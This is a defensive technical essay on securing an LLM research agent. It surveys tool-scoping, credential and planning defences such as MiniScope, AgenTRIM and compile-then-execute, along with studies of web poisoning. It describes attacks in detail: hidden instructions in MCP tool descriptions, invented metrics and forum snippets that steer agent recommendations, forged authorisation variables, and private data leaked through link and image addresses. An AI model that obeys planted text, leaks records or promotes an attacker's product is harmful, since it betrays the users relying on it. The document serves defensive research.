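A developer can sometimes replace free text with a fixed set of choices. The supplier assistant could have a search function with arguments for the supplier and a topic, such as recalls, insolvency or strikes. The harness would then write the query from a template, so no price from the purchase records could enter it. Over many searches, the choice of supplier and topic could still reveal a few bits of information to anyone who sees the queries. A bigger drawback is that the assistant couldn't follow up an unexpected lead, such as a lawsuit mentioned in a news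 story. A developer could allow free-text search until the assistant first looks up an order, and only template searches after that.

A valid call can still be wrong. The model might look up the wrong supplier, or a planted instruction might make it read one supplier's prices when the manager asked only about deliveries. OpenAI warns that a model may invent values when its input doesn't fit the required structure. If the manager mentions a fourth supplier, the model might choose one of the three on the list. The list should therefore include a "none of these" value that makes the harness report the gap. Listing every lookup at the end of the report would also help the manager notice a wrong choice.

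### Hostile tool descriptions

When an agent uses a third-party MCP server, a stranger, rather than the developer, may write the tool schemas. The server supplies each tool's name, description and arguments, and the harness passes these to the model. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) warns that a malicious server can hide instructions in tool descriptions and use them to steal data.

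A tool's description is a particularly effective place for a planted instruction. The model has to read the description to know how to use the tool, and OpenAI's interface puts function definitions in the system message, alongside the developer's instructions. A hostile tool's description can also influence how the model uses other tools, even if the model never calls the hostile one.

A function's argument list can also be used to extract private data. OpenAI gives the example of a flight-booking server whose function for reading schedules asks for a summary of the conversation, the user's annual income and their home address. A call that supplies all three is valid, so checking it against the schema won't catch the problem. Strict mode could make the problem worse, because it requires the model to provide a value for every listed argument. Trusting the server's developer isn't always enough,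 since the developer may consider such requests reasonable.

Servers can also label a tool as read-only, but the specification tells clients not to trust such labels unless they trust the server. OpenAI notes that a tool labelled read-only may still change data. If a harness skips approval for tools with this label, the server controls which of its tool calls a person reviews.

Someone at the company should read every definition before use, remove unnecessary arguments and, if possible, rewrite the descriptions. Because a server can change its tools later, the harness should store the approved definitions and refuse altered ones until someone has reviewed them. It should also add its own prefix to each tool name, since two servers may both offer a tool called `search`. The proxy in *Prompts Don't Protect* doesn't defend against malicious descriptions, so controlling which tools an agent can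 call doesn't replace this review. The supplier assistant can avoid the problem by using only functions that its developer wrote.

### The number of functions

Replacing one broad function with narrow ones makes the tool list longer. The web-request function could retrieve prices, certificates, complaints and contracts, while narrow functions might need a separate schema for each. Developers have to write and maintain each schema, and some models choose less accurately from long lists. OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn and letting the model search for rarely used ones.

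Enumerated arguments can keep the list of functions short without giving the agent more authority. The supplier lookup can handle both prices and deliveries because both calls only read, and the same people are allowed to see both kinds of record. Combining reading and deleting in one function would also shorten the list, but the developer could no longer offer one without the other.

OpenAI also recommends combining functions that the model always calls in sequence. In its example, a program that always marks a location after looking it up can do both in one call. This is efficient, but it turns a read-only function into one that also writes. It is better to combine only functions with the same level of risk. If the list of functions is still long after that, the agent may be serving several tasks, each of which probably needs only a few of them.

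## Limiting tools and credentials to one task

If an agent serves several tasks, the harness can offer only the tools for the current task and withdraw them when the task ends. It can also choose the tools again before every step. Choosing later can match the tools more closely to the agent's needs, but by then the agent may have read an attacker's text.

| Time of the decision | Who decides | Can untrusted text influence the decision? |
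|---|---|---|
| During development | The developer | Hardly, unless a third party writes the tool descriptions |
| At the start of a task | The harness, a model or the user, going by the request | Only if the request contains pasted or uploaded text |
| Before each step | The harness or a model, going by what has happened so far | Yes, unless the design keeps tool results out of the decision |

Companies usually grant people access by job role because nobody has time to reset an employee's permissions for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents remove this obstacle. An agent's task arrives as text, so a program can read it and work out the permissions it needs when someone assigns the work.

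The program can get them wrong, though. The estimate may be too narrow or too broad (*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, 2026), or both at once, leaving out access the task needs while granting unrelated access to sensitive data (*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, 2026). A manipulated prompt can also make the program grant more than the user intended (*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, 2026).

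### Public research first, private data second

The simplest method, the split into two runs that OpenAI suggests, needs no estimate. For the supplier assistant, it could work as follows:

1. The manager names three bolt suppliers. The harness starts a run with web search and page fetching, but without the order lookup or the database password.
2. The model researches certifications, recalls and signs of financial trouble, and writes notes with sources. The harness saves the notes and ends the run.
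3. The harness starts a second run with an empty context. It adds the notes, the order lookup and the calculation sandbox, but no web tools.
4. The model calculates prices and delays, and writes the comparison.

The first run can leak the manager's question but no purchase records, because it never receives any. The second run can read the records but can't send a search query or request a page.

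The notes are the weak point because the first run might copy instructions into them from a supplier's page. If a copied instruction is to rank that supplier first, the second run could obey it and distort the comparison. An instruction could also make the second run hide a rival's price in the address of a link or image in the report. The harness should therefore remove images from the report and keep only links to pages that the first run opened.

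A form is safer than free-form notes. It might have fields for the certificate's expiry date, the number of recalls, whether the supplier has filed for insolvency, and the source of each fact. An attacker can't fit an instruction into a date or yes-or-no field, but can still plant a false date. The form leaves out detail, but the harness can attach the full notes to the finished report for the manager without showing them to the second run.

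The harness can also research each supplier in a separate run. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a map-reduce pattern in which a separate model without harmful tools processes each document and returns a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no. A malicious document can then corrupt only the answer for that document. With separate runs, a supplier's page could improve that supplier's entry, but the supplier could affect a rival's entry only if it had written one of the pages about that rival.

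Nothing should pass automatically from the second run back to the web. If the records show late deliveries in spring, the manager can start a new web run and ask about strikes at the factory. The search company still learns something from the question, but a person has chosen what to reveal. Each such lead takes an extra round of work.

Removing the web tools partway through a single run is easier to build than splitting the work into two runs, but it leaves every page the agent has read in its context. With two runs, the second receives only the notes or the form.

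### Credentials for one task

Removing a tool achieves little if the agent can still find the password it uses, as the deletion at PocketOS showed. For each task, the harness can request a new credential that only allows reading orders for the suppliers the manager named and that expires after an hour. The harness should hold the credential itself and revoke it when the task ends. The web run gets no credential.

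*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* argues that limiting credentials to one task protects just as well when agents become more capable, because an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have. This holds as long as the agent can't get hold of other credentials.

Giving a credential a short lifetime mainly limits what a thief can do with it later. It does little against misuse during the task, since copying 2,000 orders takes seconds. Narrow permissions therefore matter more than the expiry time. If a long research run outlasts its credential, the harness should renew it without involving the model.

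### MiniScope and permissions for connected apps

Choosing permissions by hand becomes difficult when users connect their own accounts. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) automates the choice for services such as Gmail and Slack. These services use OAuth, a standard that lets users give an app limited access without sharing a password. Each OAuth permission, called a scope, allows a fixed set of operations.

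MiniScope works in five steps:

1. The agent starts with no permissions. It turns the user's request into a plan that lists the operations it wants to perform.
2. A solver finds the least powerful set of scopes that covers the plan.
3. The user approves or refuses any new scope. Approval can last for one operation, for the session or permanently.
4. The agent receives a session token. MiniScope checks each call against the approved scopes and adds the user's real credentials only if the call passes, so the agent never sees them.
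5. When the session ends, MiniScope discards every permission that the user didn't make permanent.

The second step is an optimisation problem because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, an app can get permission for 24 of the 37 operations in more than one way. Let x(v) be 1 if the solver chooses scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and let cost(v) be the number of operations that v allows. The solver minimises

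Σ cost(v) · x(v)

on the condition that the chosen scopes cover every operation in the plan. Suppose a plan needs two operations. One broad scope covers both and allows ten operations in total, while two narrow scopes cover one each and allow three and four. The solver picks the narrow ones, at a cost of 7 instead of 10.

Untrusted text can influence which permissions an agent requests, but the user decides whether to grant them. For example, a user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope prompts the user for full access to Gmail. The user can then refuse, and has reason to be suspicious because a simple reply shouldn't need full access.

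Zhu and colleagues tested the solver on requests that a language model had written for ten real services. They also had five models choose scopes for the same plans. Proprietary models such as GPT-5 found the minimal set 70–83% of the time, while the two open models found it 20–34% of the time. This is a good reason to leave the choice to ordinary code. MiniScope added only 1–6% to the agent's running time.

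The solver also found excess permissions in commercial products. ChatGPT's Gmail connection requested scopes that allowed 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra operations included changing and deleting emails, although the product only offered to read them. OpenAI may have changed this since.

The evaluation measures neither attack success nor task completion. Zhu and colleagues argue instead that the design guarantees that a call outside the approved scopes fails whatever the model does, and that a harmless task continues as before once the user approves it. The first claim is convincing, but the second depends on users approving the right things. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18–60% of requests needed a confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. At that rate, many people would probably stop reading the prompts, as Claude Code's users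 did.

MiniScope also isn't designed to stop misuse within an approved scope. Permission to read a mailbox covers every message in it. A planted instruction could therefore make a research agent look up an unrelated confidential email and put its contents in a web search without the user seeing a new permission request.

### AgenTRIM and decisions at each step

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that updates the agent's set of permitted tools before each step. Before deployment, the system lists the tools in the agent's code, runs each one to confirm what it does, and rewrites the descriptions to match. It then labels tools that change something as high-risk and tools that only read as low-risk.

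During a task, the agent proposes its next calls, and AgenTRIM applies a fixed rule:

- If every proposed tool is low-risk, the agent may use any low-risk tool.
- If every proposed tool is high-risk, the agent may use only the ones it proposed.
- If the proposal mixes the two, the agent may use only low-risk tools and has to propose the high-risk call again later.

The rule is ordinary code, but a second language model then makes the final decision to approve or reject each high-risk call. This model receives only a short summary of the task's progress, which another model call writes from the user's request, the tool calls so far and their results. The summary keeps raw web pages away from the second model, but an attacker's text in the tool results could still influence the summary.

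Betser and colleagues tested AgenTRIM on AgentDojo, the benchmark also used to test Progent. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 versions with planted instructions. Of five attack styles, the table gives results for the one that was most successful against the unprotected GPT-4o agent.

| Model | Attack success rate | With AgenTRIM | Ordinary tasks completed | With AgenTRIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
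| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 2.3% | 71.1% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.9% | 2.9% | 67.4% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.2% | 4.3% | 70.1% | 72.2% |

The protection barely reduced the number of completed tasks, if at all. With GPT-4o, the agent even completed more tasks, probably because the progress summaries stopped it from repeating the same call. But the average task took 8.84 seconds instead of 4.92 and cost about twice as much. These models are old, and newer ones would resist more of the attacks without the protection.

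AgenTRIM's low average failure rate understates the risk to research agents, because most of the remaining failures came from a single planted instruction to visit another website, which research agents do all the time. The instruction appeared in all 21 Slack tasks and worked about half the time. AgenTRIM treats page reading as low-risk, so the tool was always available and the judge never checked the call. Only three to five of the other 606 or so attacks succeeded per run.

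Betser and colleagues suggest that organisations with confidential data relabel reading tools as high-risk. A research agent would then need the judge's approval to fetch each page. When they labelled every tool high-risk, the agent completed substantially fewer tasks, though the drop might be smaller if only page fetching were labelled that way.

### Risk-Aware Causal Gating

Iyer and Suresh Babu's method, Risk-Aware Causal Gating, selects which tools the agent can see at each step without using a language model. It uses the three risk tiers from their rubric and hides a risky tool until the task requires it and a trusted source has authorised it.

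The harness keeps a set s of facts established so far, such as "the agent has found the email" or "the user has confirmed the recipient". Each tool t has a set R(t) of facts it needs before it can run and a set A(t) of authorisation variables, which are facts that show someone has approved its use. A medium- or high-risk tool is admissible only if

R(t) ⊆ s and A(t) ⊆ s

Suppose the user asks the agent to answer Dana's email about a budget. The sending tool requires a draft and the variable `recipient_confirmed`, and the harness hides the tool until that variable is set. If the email contains an instruction to forward the thread to an outsider, the agent can't do so while the tool is hidden.

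Before each step, the method looks for the best sequence of tools that leads from the current facts to the goal. It gives each sequence π a score, and the lowest score wins:

score(π) = Σ c(t) + λ Σ risk(t)

Here c(t) is the cost of using a tool, which is 1 in the experiments. The risk is 0 for a low-risk tool, 1 for a medium-risk one and 4 for a high-risk one. The developer chooses λ, which sets how many extra steps are worth taking to avoid a risky tool.

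Suppose an agent needs a supplier's certificate. It could email the supplier, which takes one high-risk step, or search, open a page and extract the document, which takes three low-risk steps. The short path scores 1 + 4λ and the safe path scores 3. With λ = 0.25, the short path wins by 2 to 3. With λ = 2, it scores 9, so the safe path wins. The two are equal at λ = 0.5, which follows from the general threshold for a path with one high-risk tool:

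λ† = (length of safe path − length of risky path) / 4

A safe path that is five steps longer has a threshold of 5/4 = 1.25. With any higher λ, the method chooses even that detour.

Finally, if the next tool on the winning path lacks authorisation, the method hides it and offers a tool that can obtain the authorisation, such as one that asks the user to confirm the recipient. If no such tool exists, the method stops and asks for help.

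Iyer and Suresh Babu tested the method on 182 tasks with simulated email, calendar and file tools. In 80 of them, a risky tool looked useful before anyone had authorised it. Each of these 80 was tested with three differently worded attacks, for a total of 240 trials. The agent was again their simulated worst case, which obeys every planted instruction it can. With λ = 2, the agent completed every task and no attack succeeded. With λ = 0.5, every attack still failed, but the agent completed only 89% of tasks because the method kept choosing short paths and then blocking them. A similar filter that ignored risk let 25% of attacks through.

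Seven hosted models, including Claude Opus 4 and Amazon's Nova Premier, gave the same result in the 240 trials: 25% with the simpler filter and 0% with the new method. They also completed every task that needed a risky tool, using about 17% more tokens.

The design of the trials largely determined these figures. An agent can't call a hidden tool, so zero was the only possible result as long as the method hid the right ones. The 25% is the share of stress tasks (20 of 80) that the researchers built with a risky shortcut. Iyer and Suresh Babu acknowledge this and name the lack of tests on independent benchmarks such as AgentDojo as the main gap. They also counted only attacks that used risky tools. A research agent that leaks a price through a search query would pass, because the rubric rates searching as low-risk.

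The protection depends on who can set the authorisation variables, because the harness checks only whether a variable is in s, not whether the approval is genuine. If a tool that reads web pages or emails can add `recipient_confirmed`, an attacker can write a message that makes it do so, and the harness will then reveal the sending tool. In 240 further trials where planted instructions forged the variables, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 25%, the same as with the simpler filter.

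Iyer and Suresh Babu therefore require that every authorisation variable come from a trusted source, such as user confirmation or a system check, and never from a tool that copies or summarises outside content. Even a trusted source can verify a fact that doesn't establish authorisation. In the benchmark, reading an email can set `recipient_confirmed` from verified details about the message. But an attacker's email from a real address also has verified details, and those details don't show that the user wants to send the attacker anything. For the supplier assistant, the harness should authorise order lookups from the names the manager typed, never from names the agent found on a page.

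### Planning before reading

All three systems let the agent read untrusted text and then decide whether its next action is acceptable. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a stricter rule that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be "impossible for that input to trigger any consequential actions". These include actions that break confidentiality, so even a web search counts when the agent holds private data. The rule also covers the agent's output, including links in its report. The two-run version of the supplier assistant nearly meets the rule if the harness checks the links.

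Another way to apply the rule is plan-then-execute. The model writes a fixed list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted, and the harness runs only those calls. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan has two steps: read the calendar, then email the result to the boss's address. An instruction planted in a calendar entry can't add a third step or, in this plan, change the recipient, but it can still change the text of the email.

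Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) add in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* that the part of the system that carries out the plan should receive only the tool for the current step. For example, while it calculates a total, it should have a calculator but no email tool. They also stress that a fixed plan doesn't protect the data that passes between steps. If one step summarises a web page and the next emails the summary, text that an attacker planted on the page can reach the recipient even though the agent followed its plan.

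The strongest recent results are in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The paper's agent, Baya, writes a complete Python program before it visits a website. The program can call a language model to interpret text, but that model has no tools and can only return data. If the program fails, Baya can rewrite it up to three times, using error messages that contain no content from the site.

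Chow and colleagues compared Baya with two agents that choose each action after seeing the result of the previous one. One had the same website functions as Baya, and the other had only a browser.

| Agent | Tasks completed (of 581) | Attack success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 77.8% | 0% | 327 seconds |
| Step by step, same functions | 66.7% | 16.2% | 87 seconds |
| Step by step, browser only | 55.1% | 25.5% | 60 seconds |

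Baya completed more tasks than either the agent with the same functions or the one with only a browser, but it took nearly four times as long as the first and more than five times as long as the second. It also resisted every attack in the tests. These attacks came from a separate benchmark and tried to make the agent do something the user hadn't asked for. Chow and colleagues don't claim to prevent attacks that only change the result, such as a review that persuades the agent to pick the wrong product. They also had to write and document the functions for each website by hand, which nobody can do for every site a research agent might visit.

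### When the plan depends on the reading

The main objection to limiting tools and credentials to one task is that researchers don't know what they will need until they start reading. For example, a news story mentions a lawsuit, the court filing names a parent company, and that company's accounts turn out to be the most important source. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a privilege violation as any action beyond the minimum that the user's task requires, but concede that this minimum is often unknown in advance. *ActGuard* (2026) makes a similar point about whole plans. Its defence asks the agent to predict only which tools it might use next, then checks the next call against that prediction without treating it as a strict allowlist.

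Fixed plans have a drawback when the results of one step should shape the next. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss an agent that answers questions from databases. If the model can't see the query results, it can't judge whether they answer the question, so it can't refine the query if they don't. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) likewise recommends planning step by step when the next step depends on a website's content, and planning in advance when the work follows a fixed routine.

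In *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) offer evidence against the objection. They examined 860 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of simulated shops, forums and other sites, and asked whether someone could write a program for each task in advance. An ordinary program was enough for 81% of them. The other 19% also needed a language model to interpret text while the program ran, but none of the tasks needed a new plan based on instructions found along the way.

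The study by Piet and colleagues is weaker evidence for research than for shopping. They judged the tasks by hand, without running an agent, and assumed that every site offered a complete set of functions. They accept that open-ended exploration may need agents that plan as they go. The tasks most like research were the 23 that used Wikipedia, and 21 of those needed a language model to interpret the pages. An attacker could therefore still influence the answers, even if the program never changed.

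A fixed program can still follow some leads. The supplier assistant's program could search for each supplier, have a model without tools check the results for lawsuits, recalls and strikes, and run a second search from a template whenever the model finds one. It would miss leads that nobody had anticipated, such as the parent company's accounts.

But the objection applies mostly to the order and content of the steps, and much less to the tools. Researching the lawsuit, the parent company and the accounts takes the same search and page-fetching tools, with different queries and addresses. The research agents described in published papers use a handful of tools for very different questions. A developer can therefore fix the tools when the task starts, let the model decide how to use them, and control each call by limiting its arguments. This gives a weaker guarantee than a fixed plan but keeps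 the freedom that research needs.

Occasionally the agent will need a tool it doesn't have, such as one that reads scanned documents. It can report this, and the manager can start another run with the extra tool. Since a web page could have prompted the request, the agent should choose from a short list of optional tools that the developer has already approved, and that list should not include email.

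The objection is strongest when private findings should guide public searches, because the agent then needs both kinds of tool in the same task. A fixed tool list doesn't solve this, and neither do MiniScope, AgenTRIM or Risk-Aware Causal Gating with their usual settings, since all of them treat reading as fairly harmless. If private findings only occasionally produce a lead, the manager can write the follow-up question and start a new web run. If nearly every question depends on such leads, separate runs will be too slow, and the company has to decide whether the research is worth the risk of leaking some of its records.

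## What a manipulated agent can still do with a minimal tool set

A company that doesn't want to risk its records can remove the order lookup, which leaves the supplier assistant with only web search and page fetching. The assistant then can't change anything and has little to leak beyond the manager's question. But it still writes a report, and a supplier who wants next year's contract may care more about influencing that report than stealing the records. Removing more tools doesn't help, because an agent that can't search or read can't do research.

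A web page can mislead an agent the way it misleads a person, by making false claims that look credible, so an attacker may not need to plant instructions.

### An invented measure of quality

Luo and colleagues tested this in 3,520 research runs on an offline collection of web pages. They took 20 kinds of product, such as portable power stations and robot vacuums, and invented five models of each. One model led on three of the four ordinary buying criteria, so it was the right recommendation. The attacker wanted the agent to choose the third-best model. A language model wrote 18 honest pages about each kind of product. A second version kept only six of these pages, to represent a niche product that few people discuss.

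The agent searched in three rounds, took notes, and wrote a report with a ranking and a top pick. The attacker added three pages on three different websites, without knowing what the agent would search for. There were three versions of the attack:

- **Promotion:** the pages claim that the attacker's product is the best overall, with statistics and expert quotations.
- **Promotion with instructions:** each of the same pages ends with a sentence asking AI assistants to make the product their top pick.
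- **An invented measure:** one page is a buying guide that agrees with the honest pages but adds a measure that reviewers supposedly overlook, such as the "Transient Load Stability Index" for power stations. It doesn't mention the attacker's product. The other two pages discuss the measure and report that the attacker's product leads on it by a wide margin. None of the three contains an instruction.

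The table combines the results for three models, Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3, with 100 runs behind each figure.

| Attack | Attacker's product chosen, 18 honest pages | Attacker's product chosen, 6 honest pages | Right product chosen, 18 honest pages | Right product chosen, 6 honest pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Promotion | 0% | 6% | 98% | 93% |
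| Promotion with instructions | 5% | 1% | 94% | 98% |
| Invented measure | 16% | 28% | 80% | 64% |

The agents read the promotional pages in every run and nearly always cited them, but they sided with the honest pages, which contradicted the promotional claims. No honest page mentioned the invented index, so none contradicted it. In one run, Kimi-K3 found the buying guide, searched for the index by name, read the attacker's laboratory report and ranked the attacker's power station first, although the station led on none of the ordinary criteria.

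With six honest pages, the invented measure changed Qwen's top pick to the attacker's product in 47.5% of runs and DeepSeek's in 7.5%. DeepSeek mentioned the measure in every report but rarely based its ranking on it.

The poor result for planted instructions is not very reassuring, because Luo and colleagues used one plain sentence per page and didn't refine it, whereas Radware refined its ShadowLeak instructions until they worked. The success of the invented measure is also hard to translate into a real-world rate, because the collection was tiny compared with the web, the search engine was simple, and the models ran with reasoning turned off.

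Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports that researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that live AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited it within a week, though most of the other topics the researchers tried weren't cited.

### Four defences against the invented measure

Luo and colleagues tested four defences on Qwen and DeepSeek, with 160 runs behind each figure.

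| Defence | Right product chosen, no attack | Right product chosen, under attack | Attacker's product chosen, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73.1% | 20.0% |
| Discarding pages that contain instructions | 100% | 73.1% | 20.0% |
| Discarding searches that stray from the question | 100% | 75.0% | 20.0% |
| Prompt to verify claims | 86.2% | 66.2% | 8.8% |
| Provenance tagging | 100% | 78.1% | 15.0% |

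The instruction detector flagged every page with a planted instruction and no legitimate pages, but this attack used no planted instructions. The detector also increased token use by about 69%. The search filter, which compared the meaning of each follow-up query with the original question, dropped 39% of searches for the invented measure and 9% of ordinary follow-ups. This didn't change the result, partly because the agent often found the attacker's pages in its first round of searches.

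The verification prompt told the agent to cross-check its sources and to distrust measures that only a few of them reported. It more than halved the attack's success rate, but mostly by making the agent reluctant to recommend anything. Even without an attack, 12.5% of runs ended with no top pick.

Provenance tagging, which Luo and colleagues designed, tracks how the agent came to look for something. If a follow-up search uses a named concept that only one site has mentioned so far, the harness labels the resulting pages as coming from a single source. The agent must not let its conclusion depend on criteria that only those pages support. The reasoning is sound because every page found by searching for an invented index will mention that index, so these pages don't independently show that it matters. But the rule applied in only about a fifth of the attacked runs.

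Tagging is also easy to bypass. Luo and colleagues replaced one of the attacker's pages with a second buying guide on another domain, so that two sites mentioned the measure from the start. Tagging then lowered the attack's success rate only from 18.8% to 17.5%, a difference of two runs. Counting websites is a poor test of whether sources are independent, because one person can register several.

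The manager could prevent much of this problem by setting the criteria before the supplier assistant begins its research. The assistant would fill in prices, certifications and recalls, and ordinary code would calculate the ranking. Any new criterion would go in a separate section of the report, with the name of whoever proposed it. Luo and colleagues didn't test this arrangement. It would stop an invented measure from automatically deciding the ranking, but a false certificate or recall could still affect the ranking, and the manager would have to judge whether a new criterion was a real discovery.

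### Thirteen words on a page that agents already read

An attacker can also edit a page that agents already find. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) describe a version of this attack, called WARP, in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. They ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Between 17% and 23% of the pages retrieved came from sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, where users write the content. The agents repeatedly retrieved the same few pages for different questions on a topic, so an attacker can choose a page to edit without knowing the exact questions users will ask.

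The researchers' software intercepted the search results and, whenever the chosen page appeared, added about 13 words to its snippet without editing any live pages. In one example, the added sentence recommended a nonexistent restaurant near Austin, and the agent called it "highly recommended" in its report.

| Agent | Received the edited extract | Cited the edited page | Named the promoted product or business |
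|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% |

The 38–51% range is described in the paper's abstract as the share of reports that cited the planted text, but in the detailed results it is the share of runs given the edited extract that named the promoted product or business.

The attack also worked when the agents read whole Reddit threads with about 130 words added at the end. The addition made up less than 4% of the retrieved text, but 30–53% of the reports that drew on an edited thread named the attacker's choice. All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model, so current agents may resist the attack better. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test commercial research agents without planting false content on the live web, but they found that 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations were to user-written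 pages, compared with 0.4% of OpenAI's.

Blocking such sites prevents this version of the attack. It lowered the average quality score of Co-STORM's reports only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, although the score may not reflect the loss of first-hand accounts. For the supplier assistant, blocking forums is probably worthwhile, since registries and regulators matter more than forum comments. But a supplier could still publish false claims on its own site.

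Filters that look for unnatural text did badly because the planted sentences were more fluent than ordinary forum posts. They would have removed the ordinary posts first.

### One unreliable page among real search results

In *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured how easily a single bad page can mislead an agent. They wrote 300 test cases with harmless questions, 60 each for misinformation, hidden advertising, bias, harmful advice and planted instructions. For each question, they added one unreliable page written by GPT-4.1-mini to five real search results. The same model judged whether each answer had the intended harmful effect.

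Attacks succeeded most often, in 90.5% of cases, against GPT-4.1-mini in a setup that searched once with the user's exact words. The same model failed in 77.8% of cases when it could write its own searches, and in 57.4% as part of a deep research agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed in only 4.6% of cases when it could write its own searches. The 300 cases were unusually difficult because Dong and colleagues kept only those that had already misled a small model, Qwen3-8B.

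Misinformation was generally the most effective kind of attack, and planted instructions were among the least effective. The gap was larger in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 newer models. Hidden instructions succeeded in 0.3% of cases on average. Three fake sources that independently recommended the same product succeeded in 24.8%, and three that cited one another succeeded in 37.2%. Resistance to prompt injection has evidently improved more than resistance to false evidence.

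Test results differ on how well the best models resist manipulation. Chen and colleagues never got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to endorse the attacker's product in their main test. But in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol recommended invented brands in 30–52% of the runs where they saw them. Bi and colleagues counted weak endorsements such as "worth considering", which may explain part of the difference.

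A warning about fake evidence lowered the range for Claude Opus 4.8 from 30–52% to 17–33%, but made little difference to GPT-5.6 Sol. Across the study's ten agents, the warning raised the share of runs with a proper independent check from about 2% to 17%. Reasoning mode helped both models that Bi and colleagues tested with and without it, lowering the rate by 9 to 20 percentage points. The agents in Luo and colleagues' experiment might therefore have done better with it on.

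Companies already sell this kind of influence. Bi and colleagues describe a Chinese television investigation from March 2026 whose makers invented a fitness tracker, the "Apollo-9", and planted reviews of it online. Several chatbots then recommended the tracker. In June, the newspaper 北京青年报 found that the trade in AI recommendations had continued under more respectable names (*一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈*, 2026).

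### Links and images in the finished report

A manipulated agent can put private data in the addresses of links and images in its report, so the data can leak after the agent has stopped running. The reader's browser or email program may request a remote image automatically. A link usually needs a click, although some chat programs open links to show a preview. These requests come from the reader's device, so the harness's limits on page fetching don't apply to them.

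Luo and colleagues cite the Imprompter attack, in which disguised prompts made agents produce image links containing private data. OpenAI advises developers to screen links in an agent's results, including image links, before opening them or passing them to users.

Images are the easier part to fix. The harness should remove remote images and raw HTML, which offers other ways to load outside content, and insert charts from the sandbox as files. No one seems to have measured how much this helps, but if a report has no remote content, the reader's device has nothing to request automatically.

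Links are harder because readers need them to check the sources. The model could cite sources by number, and the harness could insert the addresses from its log of opened pages. The model then can't compose an address that contains a price. It can still choose which source to cite, so an attacker with several pages in the log could learn a few bits from a reader's click. Listing every opened page at the end, with no links in the text, would remove that choice but make the report harder to check.

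### Loops that run up the bill

An attacker can also waste the user's money. Luo and colleagues describe one attack that plants decoy problems in web pages to make a reasoning model think for longer, and another that traps agents in repeated actions. Only one of the 34 studies they reviewed covered cost. That study, of deep research agents, rated draining the user's budget as the riskiest of 14 classes of attack. A wasteful run can be hard to recognise because a research agent is supposed to investigate topics in depth.

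Cost rises faster than the number of calls, because the model rereads its whole context before each new one. If every call adds t tokens, the model processes roughly this many over n calls:

total tokens = t · n(n + 1) / 2

At 2,000 tokens per page, 30 calls use about 0.9 million tokens and 300 calls use about 90 million. Ten times as many calls therefore cost almost a hundred times as much, before any discount for text the provider has cached.

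OpenAI's `max_tool_calls` setting limits this growth, but it doesn't stop a decoy problem from making the model think for too long between calls, so the harness also needs limits on output tokens, total spending and time. No published test seems to measure how well such limits work against these attacks, but a limit enforced by ordinary code still caps the loss.

A tight cap on searches can make the report easier to manipulate. When Dong and colleagues forced GPT-4.1-mini to use every search it was allowed, attack success fell from 49.9% with three searches to 36.7% with nine. Raising the cap made no difference when the model could stop early. The developer should measure how many searches ordinary tasks use and set the cap comfortably above that. If a run reaches the cap, the agent can write its report from what it has and list the questions it didn't finish.

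### When a person reads the report first

A misleading report can be a smaller harm than a stolen file or a deleted database, because a person reads it before anything happens. The manager can reject a bad recommendation, ask a colleague or order a few sample bolts, but nobody can take back a leaked price list. This is a good reason to let an agent recommend a supplier but not place the order.

But the manager uses the assistant to avoid reading all those pages, and a manipulated report may not look suspicious. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, poisoned reports were more similar to the clean report on the same question than clean reports on related questions were to one another. In Dong and colleagues' study, agents that wrote their own searches scored slightly higher for helpfulness with the bad page than without it (92.2 versus 91.4 out of 100). A language model gave those scores, so they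 don't show how human readers would react.

Checking the citations may not help either, because the cited page contains the false claim and the report matches it. A site can also show the agent one page and the manager another, as Paul's fake coffee shop did.

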